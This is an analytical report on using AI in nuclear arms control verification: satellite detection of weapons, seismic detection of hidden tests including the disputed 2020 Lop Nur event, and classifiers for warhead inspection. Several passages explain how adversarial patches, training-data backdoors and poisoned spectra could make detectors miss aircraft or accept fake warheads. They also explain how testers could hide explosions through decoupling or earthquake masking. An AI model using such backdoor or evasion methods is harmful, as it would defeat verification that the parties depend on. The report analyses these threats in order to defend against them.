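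Looks are not independent when the same thing spoils all of them. If a cover that works on the first pass also works on the next eleven, the extra looks add nothing, and the chance of finding at least one of the ten violations falls to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If all ten are under the same kind of cover, so that they are found or missed together, the chance falls to 5%. A detector can also cause repeated misses by itself. The network that could not recognise type 4 aircraft at a new airport would have kept missing them for as long as they were parked at that angle. Bad weather can last for weeks, and a country that knows the satellites' timetable can work between passes.

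Repeated observations are more independent when they use different sensors, viewing angles and times of day. Smartt and colleagues note that satellites have traditionally taken images at about 10:30 a.m. or 1:30 p.m. They are studying a commercial service designed to offer up to 30 imaging opportunities a day. Using a different detector or an independent second team would also help, as it would in a warning centre.

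Searching more often also produces more false leads. Twelve searches of a million tiles, with a 0.1% false positive rate, would produce 12,000 false leads. Many would be the same water tank or farm building flagged again. An analyst could dismiss each of these once and set the software to ignore that location, but a country could later put something illegal there.

### Scarce examples and deception

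It is hard to train a network to recognise a particular country's nuclear weapons because few labelled images of them exist. Among the public image collections that Smartt and colleagues used, one has 32,716 cars and another has a million objects in 60 general classes, such as aircraft and trucks. A network trained on either would not learn to distinguish a Chinese missile launcher from a heavy crane. Governments have better images, but few examples of a new weapon.

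The air defence study shows that about 100 sites can be enough to train a detector when the sites look alike. Cooperative displays would also help, because each declared bomber or launcher would give the other side a correctly labelled example. Change detection needs fewer labels. *Change Detection in Satellite Imagery With Region Proposal Networks* distinguishes changes in known objects, such as vehicles, from unanticipated changes, such as new piles of earth. Software is worse at detecting unanticipated changes, but it could still have drawn an analyst's attention to the digging in the Chinese desert without having been trained on images of domes.

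Decoys and camouflage are a more direct threat. A wooden tank can fool a camera, but radar echoes depend on an object's material and internal structure as well as its shape. In June 2026 the Danish armed forces tested several decoys and methods of concealment against radar satellites. Some of the decoys were metal and built to imitate the echoes of real equipment. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* presents the trial as a success for its satellites but does not report how many decoys they identified. The Danish forces also used the results to improve their own concealment, so radar's advantage may not last. In 2023 another company, Preligens, announced that its software still detected Tu-95 bombers under new coverings at the Russian base of Engels, but it did not give an error rate.

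Under a treaty, a cheater would gain little by adding a fake bomber, because it would count towards the cheater's own limit. Decoys would be more useful for hiding real weapons. A dummy launcher could stay at the base after the real one has left, or an inflatable cover could make a loaded silo look empty. Codes would not prevent this, because anyone can paint the same code on a dummy. Comparing optical and radar images would make it harder, since the decoy would have to fool both.

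An attacker could also target the classifier itself. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) discusses such threats to satellite analysis and cites experiments with two methods. One is an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a network misread whatever it is attached to. Patches are much easier to use here than against a missile warning satellite with kilometre-wide pixels, because at 30 cm per pixel a painted panel three metres square covers 100 pixels. The other is a backdoor. An attacker adds altered images to the training set so that the trained network works normally until a chosen mark appears, then fails to detect the aircraft next to it.

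A person would easily notice a strange pattern on a bomber's wing, and paint has little effect on radar. Such patches are therefore most dangerous where nobody checks the images that the software has passed as empty. The agreed codes would give a cheater an excuse to paint unusual shapes on aircraft, so an agreement should specify the codes' design. Backdoors are harder to notice, and the best protection against them is to control who supplies and labels the training images.

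Fake images are a separate problem. A July 2026 post in the Federation of American Scientists' *Publication Archive* criticises Google for a new feature that produces deepfake satellite imagery. Fakes are less of a threat to a government that receives images directly from its own satellites. They matter more when a government tries to convince the public that another state has broken an agreement. Morić and Korda want states to use commercial images for this, to avoid revealing what their spy satellites can do. The accused state could dismiss a genuine image as a fake, but other governments could check by ordering their own images of the same place from different companies.

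### Roofs and consent

Better image recognition will not reveal a launcher inside a concrete garage. Radar passes through cloud and some fabrics, but not metal or thick concrete. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in shelters when they are not on patrol, and some submarines use underground bases. Analysts can learn something from the surroundings, as they did at Natanz, but traffic outside a garage is weak evidence of how many launchers it contains. Satellites have occasionally recorded convoys carrying nuclear weapons, but Morić and Korda doubt they could do so regularly.

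They reply that large deceptions leave more traces than small ones. Digging a silo the size of an American Minuteman silo produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and a hidden stock of warheads needs fences, guards and bunkers. This argument is persuasive for hundreds of new silos, but much less so for a few extra warheads on existing missiles, the violation that the United States could not rule out in 2024.

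Catching violations of that size requires the host's consent. Russia already objects to American inspectors at its nuclear bases, and it may dislike opening silos on request almost as much. Other countries' satellites could also record the displays, and the images could help an attacker choose targets. Morić and Korda answer that the host would control what it showed, and that governments have published clearer photographs of their own warheads than a satellite could take. They also suggest an informal arrangement that would need no ratification and that China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan could join.

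According to one passage in the proposal, this could give as much transparency as New START, but according to another, it would at first be less likely to detect violations. The second claim is more plausible, because a satellite cannot check whether a cone contains nuclear material or look under a cover that the host refuses to lift. But if a country had agreed to open any silo on request and then kept one shut, the other side would know where to direct its satellites and what to ask about.

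## Detecting nuclear tests from seismic and other signals

Satellites can photograph the entrance to a test tunnel but not an explosion inside it. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* examined images of test sites in China, Russia, the United States and North Korea taken between July 2023 and March 2024. The images showed maintenance at all four sites and no sign of an imminent test, but they could not rule out small nuclear experiments underground. To detect those, governments rely on the waves an explosion sends through rock and on any radioactive gas that leaks out.

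### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its signatories share this "zero-yield" reading, according to a group of advisers to the treaty organisation (CTBTO, 2019). Experiments in which the plutonium never sustains a chain reaction remain legal.

By February 2026, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it. It takes effect only when all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States told the UN in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification.

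The treaty organisation in Vienna already runs the International Monitoring System, the treaty's sensor network. The plan is for 337 facilities, made up of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. In February 2026, 307 of these were in operation, according to Floyd (2026), the organisation's executive secretary.

| Type of station | Planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground, mainly from underground explosions and earthquakes |
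| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans, which carries so far that a few stations are enough |
| Infrasound | 60 | Air pressure waves too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at some stations radioactive xenon gas |

Only the radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear. They can do this only if radioactive material leaks from the explosion and the wind carries it to a station before too much of it decays. Xenon-133, one of the most useful isotopes, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. The treaty also allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspected test, but only once it enters into force.

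### From a tremor to a reviewed event

Seismometers record the ground's motion continuously. The standard software divides the average motion in a short, recent window by the average in a longer one, and reports a detection if the ratio is above the station's threshold. For example, if the ground moved by 10 units on average over the past minute and by 40 over the past second, the ratio is four. Kitov (2026) points out in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation* that ignoring the shape of the signal makes this method both robust and weak.

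Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over a few kilometres. Software shifts their recordings to line up a wave from one direction and then adds them, which strengthens the wave more than the noise. At best, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by the square root of the number of seismometers. An array of 16 can detect signals down to a quarter of the strength a single seismometer needs, a difference of at most 0.6 on the magnitude scale.

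The data centre in Vienna then looks for sets of detections that one event could have caused. If an event happens at time t₀, its first wave should reach station i at

tᵢ = t₀ + Tᵢ(latitude, longitude, depth)

where Tᵢ is the travel time through the Earth. The software adjusts the time and place until the predicted arrivals match the recorded ones, normally to within about two seconds. There are four unknowns, so it needs at least four arrival times, or fewer if an array also gives the wave's direction. It estimates the magnitude from the size of the waves, corrected for distance. Each step of one on the scale means waves ten times as large.

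Three automatic passes produce a draft list of events, which analysts correct to create the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Kitov writes that only about 60% of the events in the bulletin came from the draft list. Analysts found the rest, some of them by searching the recordings from scratch.

Even the finished bulletin is incomplete. It contains more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025 for a large area around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site in the western region of Xinjiang. Small earthquakes are normally much more common than large ones, but the bulletin has fewer events below about magnitude 4.0 than that pattern predicts, so many are evidently missing.

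### NET-VISA

In 2009 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth began to rebuild the association step as a problem in probability. Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA*, describe the result, a program that looks for the set of events that best explains everything the stations did and did not detect. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The first term on the right describes how seismic events usually occur. They happen at random at a steady average rate, mostly where earthquakes have occurred before, and small ones outnumber large ones. The model also allows a small share of events to occur anywhere on Earth, because a country hiding a test might choose an area with few earthquakes, where a model based only on past earthquakes would be more likely to miss it.

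The second term describes the waves and the stations. For each station, it includes how likely the station is to detect an event of a given size, depth and distance, how far the arrival time may differ from the prediction, and how often the station reports false detections. Arora and his colleagues estimated these quantities from past records.

A station that detected nothing therefore also counts as evidence. Suppose each of five stations has an 80% chance of detecting a certain event and a 2% chance of reporting a stray detection when the event's signal would arrive. Each matching detection multiplies the odds that the event is real by 40 (0.8/0.02), and each non-detection multiplies them by about 0.2 (0.2/0.98). If the odds of such an event at that place and time start at one in 100,000, three matches and two non-detections raise them to about one in 38, and the program rejects the event.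 Four matches and one non-detection raise them to about five to one, and the program accepts it.

There are far too many possible sets of events to score them all. The program proposes an event that would explain some of the detections, then tries moving it, reassigning detections between events, and deleting events. It keeps the changes that raise the total probability. This quickly finds a good explanation, but not necessarily the best one.

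In tests against the bulletin, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the software the data centre was using. Arora later reported a similar result from the data centre, where the program had run continuously since June 2012. It cut missed events by a factor of two to three with the same rate of false events. The comparison is fair because the false-event rate was held fixed, and nobody has published one like it for missile warning. *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference*, by Arora, Russell and colleagues, reports that an earlier version also found events that the analysts had missed.

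Analysts now use NET-VISA, among other tools, to check and add to the draft list. It was not designed to determine whether an event was an explosion, and it cannot recover a signal that the stations' detectors missed.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and produces mainly P waves, which compress the rock and arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong S waves, which are slower and shake the rock sideways. A high ratio of P to S waves, especially at high frequencies, therefore suggests an explosion. The ratio also depends on the rock the waves pass through and on the station's direction from the fault, so a measurement from one station can be misleading.

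Earthquakes also tend to produce larger surface waves, which travel along the ground, than explosions with P waves of the same size, so seismologists distinguish the two by comparing a magnitude measured from the P waves with one measured from the surface waves. North Korea's first two tests had surface waves large enough to make seismologists revise the usual dividing line. The surface waves of very small events may be too faint to measure.

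With good recordings from several directions, seismologists can work out the forces at the source, which they write as a 3 × 3 matrix called a moment tensor. The sum of its diagonal entries describes a change in volume. For an ideal explosion, the three diagonal entries are equal and positive, while for slip along a fault they add up to zero. Depth can also rule out a test, since nobody can place a bomb 20 km down.

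These methods can work well near a test site. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck close to the Lop Nur test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves resembled those of earlier local earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. But the event now in dispute had a magnitude of 2.75, and P waves from an event of that size are about a hundred times smaller than those from the 2022 earthquake.

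### What neural networks add

A neural network can use the whole seismic recording instead of a few ratios chosen in advance. Linville, Pankow and Draelos trained two kinds of network to tell earthquakes from blasts, using five years of events in Utah (*Deep Learning Models Augment Analyst Decisions for Event Discrimination*, 2019). Both matched the analysts' labels more than 98% of the time, and most of the mismatches were the analysts' errors. This is impressive, but the blasts were mostly industrial, the region had many stations, and the networks had been trained on plenty of other blasts from the same region.

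In *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2023), Barama and colleagues trained a network to classify signals as P waves from nuclear tests, P waves from earthquakes, or noise. It was correct for more than 95% of the signals in its validation set. They kept the North Korean tests out of training so they could evaluate the network on a new region and new pairs of source and station, and they described the results as promising. This is the right kind of test, but six explosions at one site are too few to estimate the network's error rate elsewhere.

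Neural networks often lose accuracy in a new region because they learn features of the local rock and mines along with the difference between a blast and an earthquake. Kong and colleagues (2022) gave a network physical measurements, including the P to S ratio, as well as the recordings, and it did better in new regions than deep learning alone. The physical measurements probably help because an explosion pushes outwards wherever it happens.

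North Korea has carried out the only known nuclear tests since 1998, the last in September 2017. Older tests at other sites provide many more examples, but most were far larger than those that now worry governments, and the stations that recorded them have since closed or changed their instruments. China's last acknowledged test was at Lop Nur in 1996, so stations built later have no recording of one there.

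Chemical explosions can provide some of the missing examples. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set one off underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the explosion imitated a nuclear bomb muffled by a tunnel. Seismologists know the exact time, place and size of such a blast, so it makes an excellent training example, though it reflects the geology of a US site.

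### Small, muffled and masked explosions

Floyd puts the monitoring system's current limit at about 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit is lower where stations are close or past tests are available for comparison. A treaty violation below the limit can be hard to identify and still be worthwhile for the country testing. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that explosions under 100 tons would be useful for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and that those between 100 and 1,000 tons could help improve more advanced designs.

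A tester can weaken the signal further by decoupling, which means firing the bomb in a large cavity so that the gas expands before it pushes on the rock. In the best case on record, in a salt dome, decoupling made the explosion look 70 times smaller. The National Academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur. A tunnel is easier to dig than a spherical cavity but less effective, and Kitov gives a factor of about five to ten for tunnels.

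Kitov estimates that a 1,000-ton explosion needs a cavity about 20 m in radius. Digging it would mean removing about 33,500 cubic metres of rock, enough to fill about 13 Olympic swimming pools, and hiding that rock from satellites. Hot gas may also escape through cracks in hard rock and reach a radionuclide station. Salt seals much better, so Kitov suggests searching salt deposits with the most sensitive methods.

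An earthquake can mask the seismic signal of a nuclear test. In 2025 Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated that a detector with a 97% chance of finding a buried 1.7-ton explosion would have only a 37% chance if an earthquake happened within about 100 seconds and 250 km of the blast. A country could exploit this by keeping a bomb ready and waiting for an earthquake. North Korea's tests have increased seismic activity around its test site. *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports 1,399 local earthquakes since testing began, or about one every five days. Most were presumably too small to hide much, and they give a classifier local examples of earthquakes to learn from.

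Mining companies usually fire many charges in sequence, which leaves a recognisable seismic pattern. But a single chemical blast produces a signal very similar to that of a nuclear blast of the same energy, and better software cannot do much to tell them apart.

### The accusation over Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, but gave no seismic data (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). China called the accusation groundless.

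Floyd (2026) replied the same day, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, that the monitoring system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. Eleven days later another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave a time of 9:18 UTC and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then confirmed that the system had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at that time. They were far below 500 tons, and the data alone could not show what had caused them. Floyd's two statements are compatible because the system had recorded something, but too little to identify as a test.

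Yeaw relied on signals from Makanchi, a station in Kazakhstan more than 700 km from Lop Nur. In the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw calls the event a "probable explosion", based on a comparison with past explosions and earthquakes, and says the signals indicated a single blast rather than the series of blasts usual in mining. Yeaw had gone further at a think tank, saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything else.

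NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also found the signal. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as in an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute a test. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that a natural event was still possible (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

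The location is just as uncertain. Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 60 km apart, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* places both more than 100 km from the former test site. With so few data, these positions could be badly wrong. At a station 750 km away, an error of three degrees in measuring a wave's direction shifts the estimated source about 39 km to one side. The coordinates therefore do not rule out the test site, though they give no evidence that the events occurred there.

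In August 1997, American officials suspected a secret Russian nuclear test after a small seismic event near the Arctic test site of Novaya Zemlya. The event was an undersea earthquake more than 100 km from the site. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) cites the case and thinks a misreading is possible again, although it also takes the lack of dissent in Congress as a sign that American intelligence had high confidence.

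### How large the explosion would have been

If the event was an explosion, its magnitude gives a rough yield. A common formula for hard rock is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in thousands of tons. A magnitude of 2.75 gives about five tons. The formula comes from much larger tests, and an error of 0.25 in the magnitude would roughly double or halve the answer. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), the independent analyst Christopher Wright estimates that a chemical explosion of "a few to several tons" could have caused the signal. The US State Department's figure is ten tons.

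*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP, 2026), multiplies the ten tons by 20 to 40 to allow for decoupling and gets 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted chemical experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is large only if somebody muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think somebody did is the belief that it was a secret nuclear test. Without decoupling, ten tons of ordinary explosive would be enough to produce the signal.

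SWP also interprets the second event as the cavity collapsing after the blast. Such collapses do happen, but two small earthquakes can also occur 12 seconds apart. A collapse would have to be in the same place as the explosion, so if SWP is right, at least one of Floyd's locations must be wrong by tens of kilometres. The paper places the epicentre beneath the test site, but the treaty organisation's data do not support that location.

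Kitov's rule implies that fully muffling a 200- to 400-ton explosion would take a spherical cavity 12 to 15 m in radius. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images. This is only weak evidence against a test, because China has been digging at the site for years and could have hidden another pile of excavated rock among the others.

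### Whether better algorithms could settle it

The geologist Lori Dengler, writing for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), guesses that AI is one reason the 2020 event has come up again, since machine learning has become much better at distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. That is possible, but DiNanno did not mention AI in the speech, and Yeaw referred only to comparisons with historic events.

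Kitov searched the monitoring system's recordings again with waveform cross-correlation, which slides a recording of a known event along new data to find the same shape. It can find signals about ten times weaker than the standard method, as long as the two events happened near each other. Kitov did not know the alleged time, so the search covered 21 to 23 June 2020, with 76 known events as templates. The bulletin had only one event in the area on those days, an unrelated magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 UTC on 22 June. Cross-correlation found 30, twelve of them on 22 June. Two thirds fell between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests they came from mining and other industry.

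Kitov did not identify any of the 30 as the alleged test, and analysts had not reviewed them. The 76 templates came from the bulletin for 2003 onwards, so none was a Chinese nuclear test. The search could also have missed an explosion far from any of them. Liang cites two specialists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who think templates from past tests could reveal new explosions of a few tons or less at the same site.

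The search also shows how many events a classifier would have to reject. Thirty events in three days is about 3,650 a year in this one area. A classifier that mistook 1% of them for nuclear tests would produce about 36 false alarms a year. Governments would be more likely to notice those near places they already suspected.

Algorithms could still narrow the possible explanations. Seismologists could use the 9:18 signal as a template to search 20 years of recordings for similar signals. Regular repeats would point to a mine or an active fault. Seismologists could also look for faint traces of the event at other stations, which would improve the location estimate and show whether the P waves were strong in every direction. If those traces are below the noise, no classifier can recover them, and a very confident score based on Makanchi alone would mostly reflect the classifier's training examples.

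China has the most useful missing data. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from closer stations, and suggested encouraging China to point others to that data. China's denials have not addressed the tremors. According to Yeaw, China refused in earlier talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows to its site in Nevada.

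Even perfect recordings would show only that something had exploded. Investigators would need radioactive traces or intelligence from another source to establish that the explosion was nuclear. The United States has not said whether it has either. Any xenon-133 released in June 2020 decayed within months. A cavity left by the explosion would last much longer, and inspectors could look for one by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface or by sending artificial tremors through the ground. They would need China's permission, because the treaty that would give them a right to inspect is not in force.

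## Inspecting warheads and nuclear facilities with software both sides trust

Satellites can count the cones on an uncovered missile, but they cannot tell a warhead from a dummy. New START inspectors could stand beside the missile, but they did not have to prove that a warhead was real. If the host declared an object non-nuclear, they could use a neutron detector to check that it gave off hardly any neutrons. Padilla, Komkov and colleagues expect future treaties to need more intrusive checks (*List Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). If a treaty required countries to destroy warheads, a country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones unless inspectors could tell them apart.

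### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays at energies that differ from one isotope to another. A detector that counts the rays at each energy produces a spectrum, which shows which isotopes an object contains and something about the materials around them. A detailed spectrum could settle whether an object is a warhead but could also reveal how the warhead works. Governments fear that disclosing this would weaken their deterrent or help another country build a bomb. Nonetheless, in 1989 the Soviet Union invited American scientists to measure the gamma spectrum of one of its weapons, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

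Inspectors could use one of two methods. In the attribute method, they check a short list of properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeds a minimum. The list has to describe real warheads, so it may itself be secret, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. In the template method, inspectors compare the object with a warhead they already believe to be genuine, which specialists call the golden copy. This method requires them to know very little about warheads, but if the golden copy is a fake, every matching fake will pass.

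*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), by Hecla and Danagoulian, suggests taking the golden copy from a randomly chosen land-based missile during a surprise visit. Countries rely on these missiles to deter attacks, so their warheads are probably real. Padilla and colleagues doubt that this is enough. The method would not work for bombs, cruise missiles or submarine warheads, which are easier to move unseen. An earlier treaty on medium-range missiles gave hosts up to six hours' notice of an inspection, long enough to swap a warhead. Hecla and Danagoulian also proposed scanning only the pit, the warhead's nuclear core. The host would have to remove the pit in private after the inspectors chose the warhead, and could flatten or shield it before the scan.

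With either method, the host can place an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The equipment takes the full measurement, compares it with the attributes or the template, and shows only a green or red light.

### Two classifiers that never store the spectrum

An ordinary information barrier records the secret spectrum and must then keep it hidden. Two related projects at Sandia National Laboratories tried to avoid recording it.

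A gamma detector produces one electrical pulse for each ray, and the height of the pulse gives the ray's energy. Padilla and colleagues' classifier looks up four weights for that energy, one for each possible answer: weapons-grade uranium, weapons-grade plutonium, a combination of uranium and plutonium with at least one of them weapons-grade, or none of these. It adds the weights to four running totals and discards the pulse. After an agreed number of pulses, the classifier reports the answer with the highest total.

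This works because the classifier is linear. If p₁ to pₙ are the pulses and W is the table of weights, then

W(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) = Wp₁ + Wp₂ + … + Wpₙ

The left side scores the finished spectrum, and the right side scores each pulse as it arrives. The two sides are not equal for the nonlinear steps in a normal neural network, so such a network would need the whole spectrum. *Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification* (Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise in which a linear first layer turns the pulses into a set of running totals, called a buffer. A small nonlinear network then classifies the buffer.

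Both teams simulated spheres of nuclear material inside random layers of shielding rather than using spectra from real warheads. They also simulated 184 medical, industrial and natural isotopes in mixtures of up to three. They counted uranium as weapons-grade if at least 90% of it was uranium-235, and plutonium if 94% was plutonium-239.

| | Linear classifier (Padilla and colleagues) | Buffered classifier (Komkov and colleagues) |
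|---|---|---|
| Spectra for training and validation | 41,595 | 72,857 |
| Spectra for testing | 5,136 | 8,096 |
| Running totals in memory | 4 | 1,024 in the best version |
| Weights applied to incoming pulses | About 32,500 | About 8.3 million |
| Accuracy in recognising weapons-grade material | 83% | 86% |
| Best comparison model that used the full spectrum | 83% | 89% |

Protecting the spectrum therefore lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. But 83% accuracy is far too low for a treaty. If the test misclassified warheads and other objects equally often, 170 of every 1,000 real warheads would fail. Repeating the measurements would not help much, because most of the errors come from the object's composition and shielding rather than from chance.

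The test was unusually hard in one respect, because it counted uranium with 89% uranium-235 as "other" material but not uranium with 90%, although their spectra are almost identical. Padilla and colleagues found that the largest source of error was mistaking "other" material for weapons-grade uranium. A treaty could avoid much of this error by choosing a less demanding boundary. In other respects the test was easier than an inspection would be, because the simulated spectra had no random noise and all had the same natural background.

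Both teams also tried to reconstruct the original spectrum from the running totals. Padilla and colleagues could not recognise the results, and human analysts could not identify any of the reconstructions that Komkov and colleagues showed them. These results are encouraging but not proof. Komkov and colleagues report illegible reconstructions for buffers of up to 512 totals, but their most accurate version used 1,024. Their reconstruction formula also assumed nothing about warheads. An intelligence agency that obtained the buffer could simulate thousands of plausible designs, calculate the totals each would produce, and look for the closest match. A thousand totals would narrow the search much more than four. Inspectors are supposed to see only the final answer, so this danger arises only if the device leaks the totals.

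### Deliberate fakes

The Sandia tests used randomly generated objects, none of them designed to fool the classifier. In *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures*, Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024) simulated three existing confirmation systems, two from Princeton and one from Sandia, and tried to deceive them. Their fakes included warheads with reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade, mixtures of other gamma-emitting isotopes, and neutron sources combined with radioactive isotopes. They concluded that many warhead signatures are not unique and that a cheater may be able to imitate them.

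They also found that systems which divide the spectrum into only a few energy bands had trouble with warheads of different ages. As plutonium ages, one of its isotopes decays into americium, which emits its own gamma rays, so a real warhead could fail to match a template made from a younger one.

A better classifier cannot distinguish two objects that produce the same spectrum, so inspectors would need a different measurement. Several groups propose shining a beam through the object instead of measuring the radiation it emits on its own. In a design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a beam of high-energy X-rays passes through the warhead and then hits a foil. Each isotope absorbs X-rays at a few exact energies, so isotopes in the warhead weaken the beam at those energies, and the same isotopes in the foil then re-emit less. The host keeps the foil's composition secret. Inspectors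 can see whether two objects produce the same signal from the same foil, but they cannot easily calculate what either object contains.

This makes fakes made of the wrong material much harder to pass off. A fake with the right material in the wrong shape could still match along one line of sight, so inspectors would have to measure from several angles. The method also needs a genuine golden copy.

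### What each side fears from the device

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) observes that an information barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier. The host has to certify that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to authenticate it, which means checking that no hidden function falsifies the result. The host may suspect a concealed memory chip in a device the inspectors built, while the inspectors may suspect that a device the host built has a switch that turns on the green light whatever is inside the box. Padilla writes in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* that the crux of the issue is the difficulty of building an electronic barrier that inspectors can authenticate.

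One remedy is for the host to supply ten identical devices. The inspectors choose one to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has tampered with only one, there is a 90% chance that the inspectors will take it apart rather than use it. If the host has tampered with all ten, the inspectors have nine chances to notice. But they cannot take apart the device they used, because it may still contain secrets. Taking a chip apart also does not always reveal what it does.

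Even a green or red light that works as intended reveals a little information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so a host would want to limit which objects inspectors could compare with its warheads.

A simple rule is easier to check than a learned model. Suppose the rule is that plutonium-240 must make up less than 10% of the plutonium. Both sides can bring samples with 5%, 9%, 11% and 20%, and see whether the light changes between 9% and 11%. They still have to trust the electronics, but they agree on what the device should do. A neural network with eight million weights has no such agreed rule. Testing it on 10,000 objects only shows how it treats similar objects, and a cheater will look for an object unlike any that were tested.

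The host could create such an object by tampering with the training data to plant a backdoor in the software. Only the host has real warheads, so it would probably supply some of the training spectra. It could add the faint signal of a harmless isotope to some spectra of ordinary material and label them "warhead". It could later put a speck of the isotope in each fake so that the software would classify it as a warhead. The inspectors' tests would not reveal the backdoor unless one of their samples happened to contain the isotope.

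In the linear classifier, the same trick would probably leave large weights at that isotope's energies, and an inspector could spot them on a graph. Padilla and colleagues consider this openness an advantage, though they leave certification and authentication to later work. It also helps a cheater, who can read the weights to learn which energies raise the score and choose isotopes accordingly. Keeping the weights secret would make that harder, but then one side would have to trust weights it had never seen.

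Some designers avoid learned models and even digital computers. The neutron-beam design uses analogue electronics so that nobody has to authenticate digital hardware. *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier* proposes a fully open template system that uses a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare spectra. The test keeps a running total of each spectrum from the lowest energy to the highest and measures the largest gap between the two totals. An inspector can check that calculation by hand. Cryptographers can also run a neural network on encrypted measurements, but the detector has to record each measurement before it is encrypted, so both sides would still have to trust the detector.

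The case for using AI to inspect warheads is therefore weak at present. Padilla and colleagues expect the simplest method that works to have the best chance in negotiations, and a learned classifier is rarely the simplest.

### AI in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly use civilian nuclear material for weapons. AI is more promising for these checks, called safeguards, because the agency can use software to choose what its staff examine without letting the software decide whether a country has cheated.

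Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describe several tools at different stages:

| Task | What software does or might do | Status in the 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting open-source text | Searches the web continuously and gives analysts documents to review and label | In use |
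| Ranking that text | Predicts which documents matter and which stage of nuclear fuel production they concern | Prototype |
| Answering questions from the agency's library | A language model retrieves passages and drafts summaries | Proposed |
| Satellite images | Flags changes at nuclear sites | Unclear |
| Surveillance video | Reduces the amount that people have to watch | Proposed |

The agency uses AI to help process satellite images, according to the report, but the report also lists this use as achievable in the near future, so its current status is unclear. The report includes no error rates or measured time savings for any of these tools.

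The agency acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017. That is about five a day, few enough for analysts to look at without AI. Automation would matter more if the agency wanted to use the far larger number of images that commercial satellites now take. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) suggests using automatic change detection to alert analysts when a building at a nuclear site has changed.

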